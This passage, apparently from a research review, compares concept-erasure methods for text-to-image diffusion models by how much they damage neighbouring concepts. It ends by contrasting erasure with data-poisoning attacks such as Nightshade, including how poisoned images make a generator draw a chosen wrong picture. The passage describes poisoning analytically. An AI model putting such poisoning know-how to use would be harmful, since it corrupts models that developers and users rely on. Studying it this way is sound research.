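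CARE has a setting that balances erasure against preservation. Upman and colleagues report that CARE preserves other concepts better than earlier methods while remaining competitive at erasing. The hound example is a reason to test neighbours that aren't among the retained concepts.

Continuing the generator's ordinary training during the edit also seems to help. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) tests this in a method that adds pairs of small matrices to the generator. Including the usual training loss raised domain accuracy, one of the paper's measures of preservation, from 60.5% to 67.8%. Freezing one matrix in each pair raised it to 72.5%. Erasure became slightly weaker, as recognition of the erased concepts rose from 4.4% to 6.0%.

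### Limiting where the edit acts

An edit can also be limited to part of a picture or prompt, and some methods change only the region where the erased concept appears. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't determine which other concepts survive. In a picture of a puppy, an edit meant to erase dogs may leave the background intact but still change the region containing the puppy.

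Guiding erasure with reference pictures can change which other concepts it damages. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), this guidance may suppress unrelated concepts that share a shape or pose with the erased one.

Other methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and intervene only when someone uses it. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) notes that such edits are only as reliable as the text signals that select what to change.

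*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025), for example, erases a concept by removing words from the prompt. It links concepts whose embeddings have high cosine similarity, then finds a cluster around the one being erased. In the paper's illustration, the cluster for "bear" includes "grizzly" and "panda". A developer who wants to keep pandas would regard the removal of "panda" as spread, even though no weights have changed.

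More thorough erasure can also do more damage to unrelated concepts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between methods that steer the generator away from a concept and methods that suppress its ability to produce the concept. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52% to 60% for the three methods that best resisted attempts to recover the erased concept, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four.

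### Where the comparison with poisoning fails

A developer who erases a concept usually tries to protect other concepts, whereas Nightshade's users want the model to produce a specific wrong picture and welcome damage to neighbouring concepts. The developer can also limit the damage by choosing a replacement close to the erased concept, while Nightshade normally uses an unrelated target.

Erasure and poisoning experiments also differ in the strength of the edit and the amount of clean data. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned for 1,000 steps with one example per step, and methods such as UCE compute their edit from text embeddings without training images. Shan and colleagues mixed their poison with tens of thousands of clean images, so the broad damage in some erasure tests may be closer to what Wu and colleagues found when they trained on memes alone.

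Erasure also provides little evidence about how attacks spread to concepts near the trigger or the target. It has no trigger, and these benchmarks don't separately test concepts near the replacement concept, which corresponds to an attack's target.

To compare erasure and poisoning directly, researchers could train two copies of the same generator to draw cats for "dog", one with an erasure method and the other with poisoned images. Both would update the same weights and stop once the prompt "dog" failed equally often. Any difference in how well they drew puppies, wolves and trucks would then come from the training objective or the accompanying data. Repeating the poisoning run with and without clean images would help separate the two.
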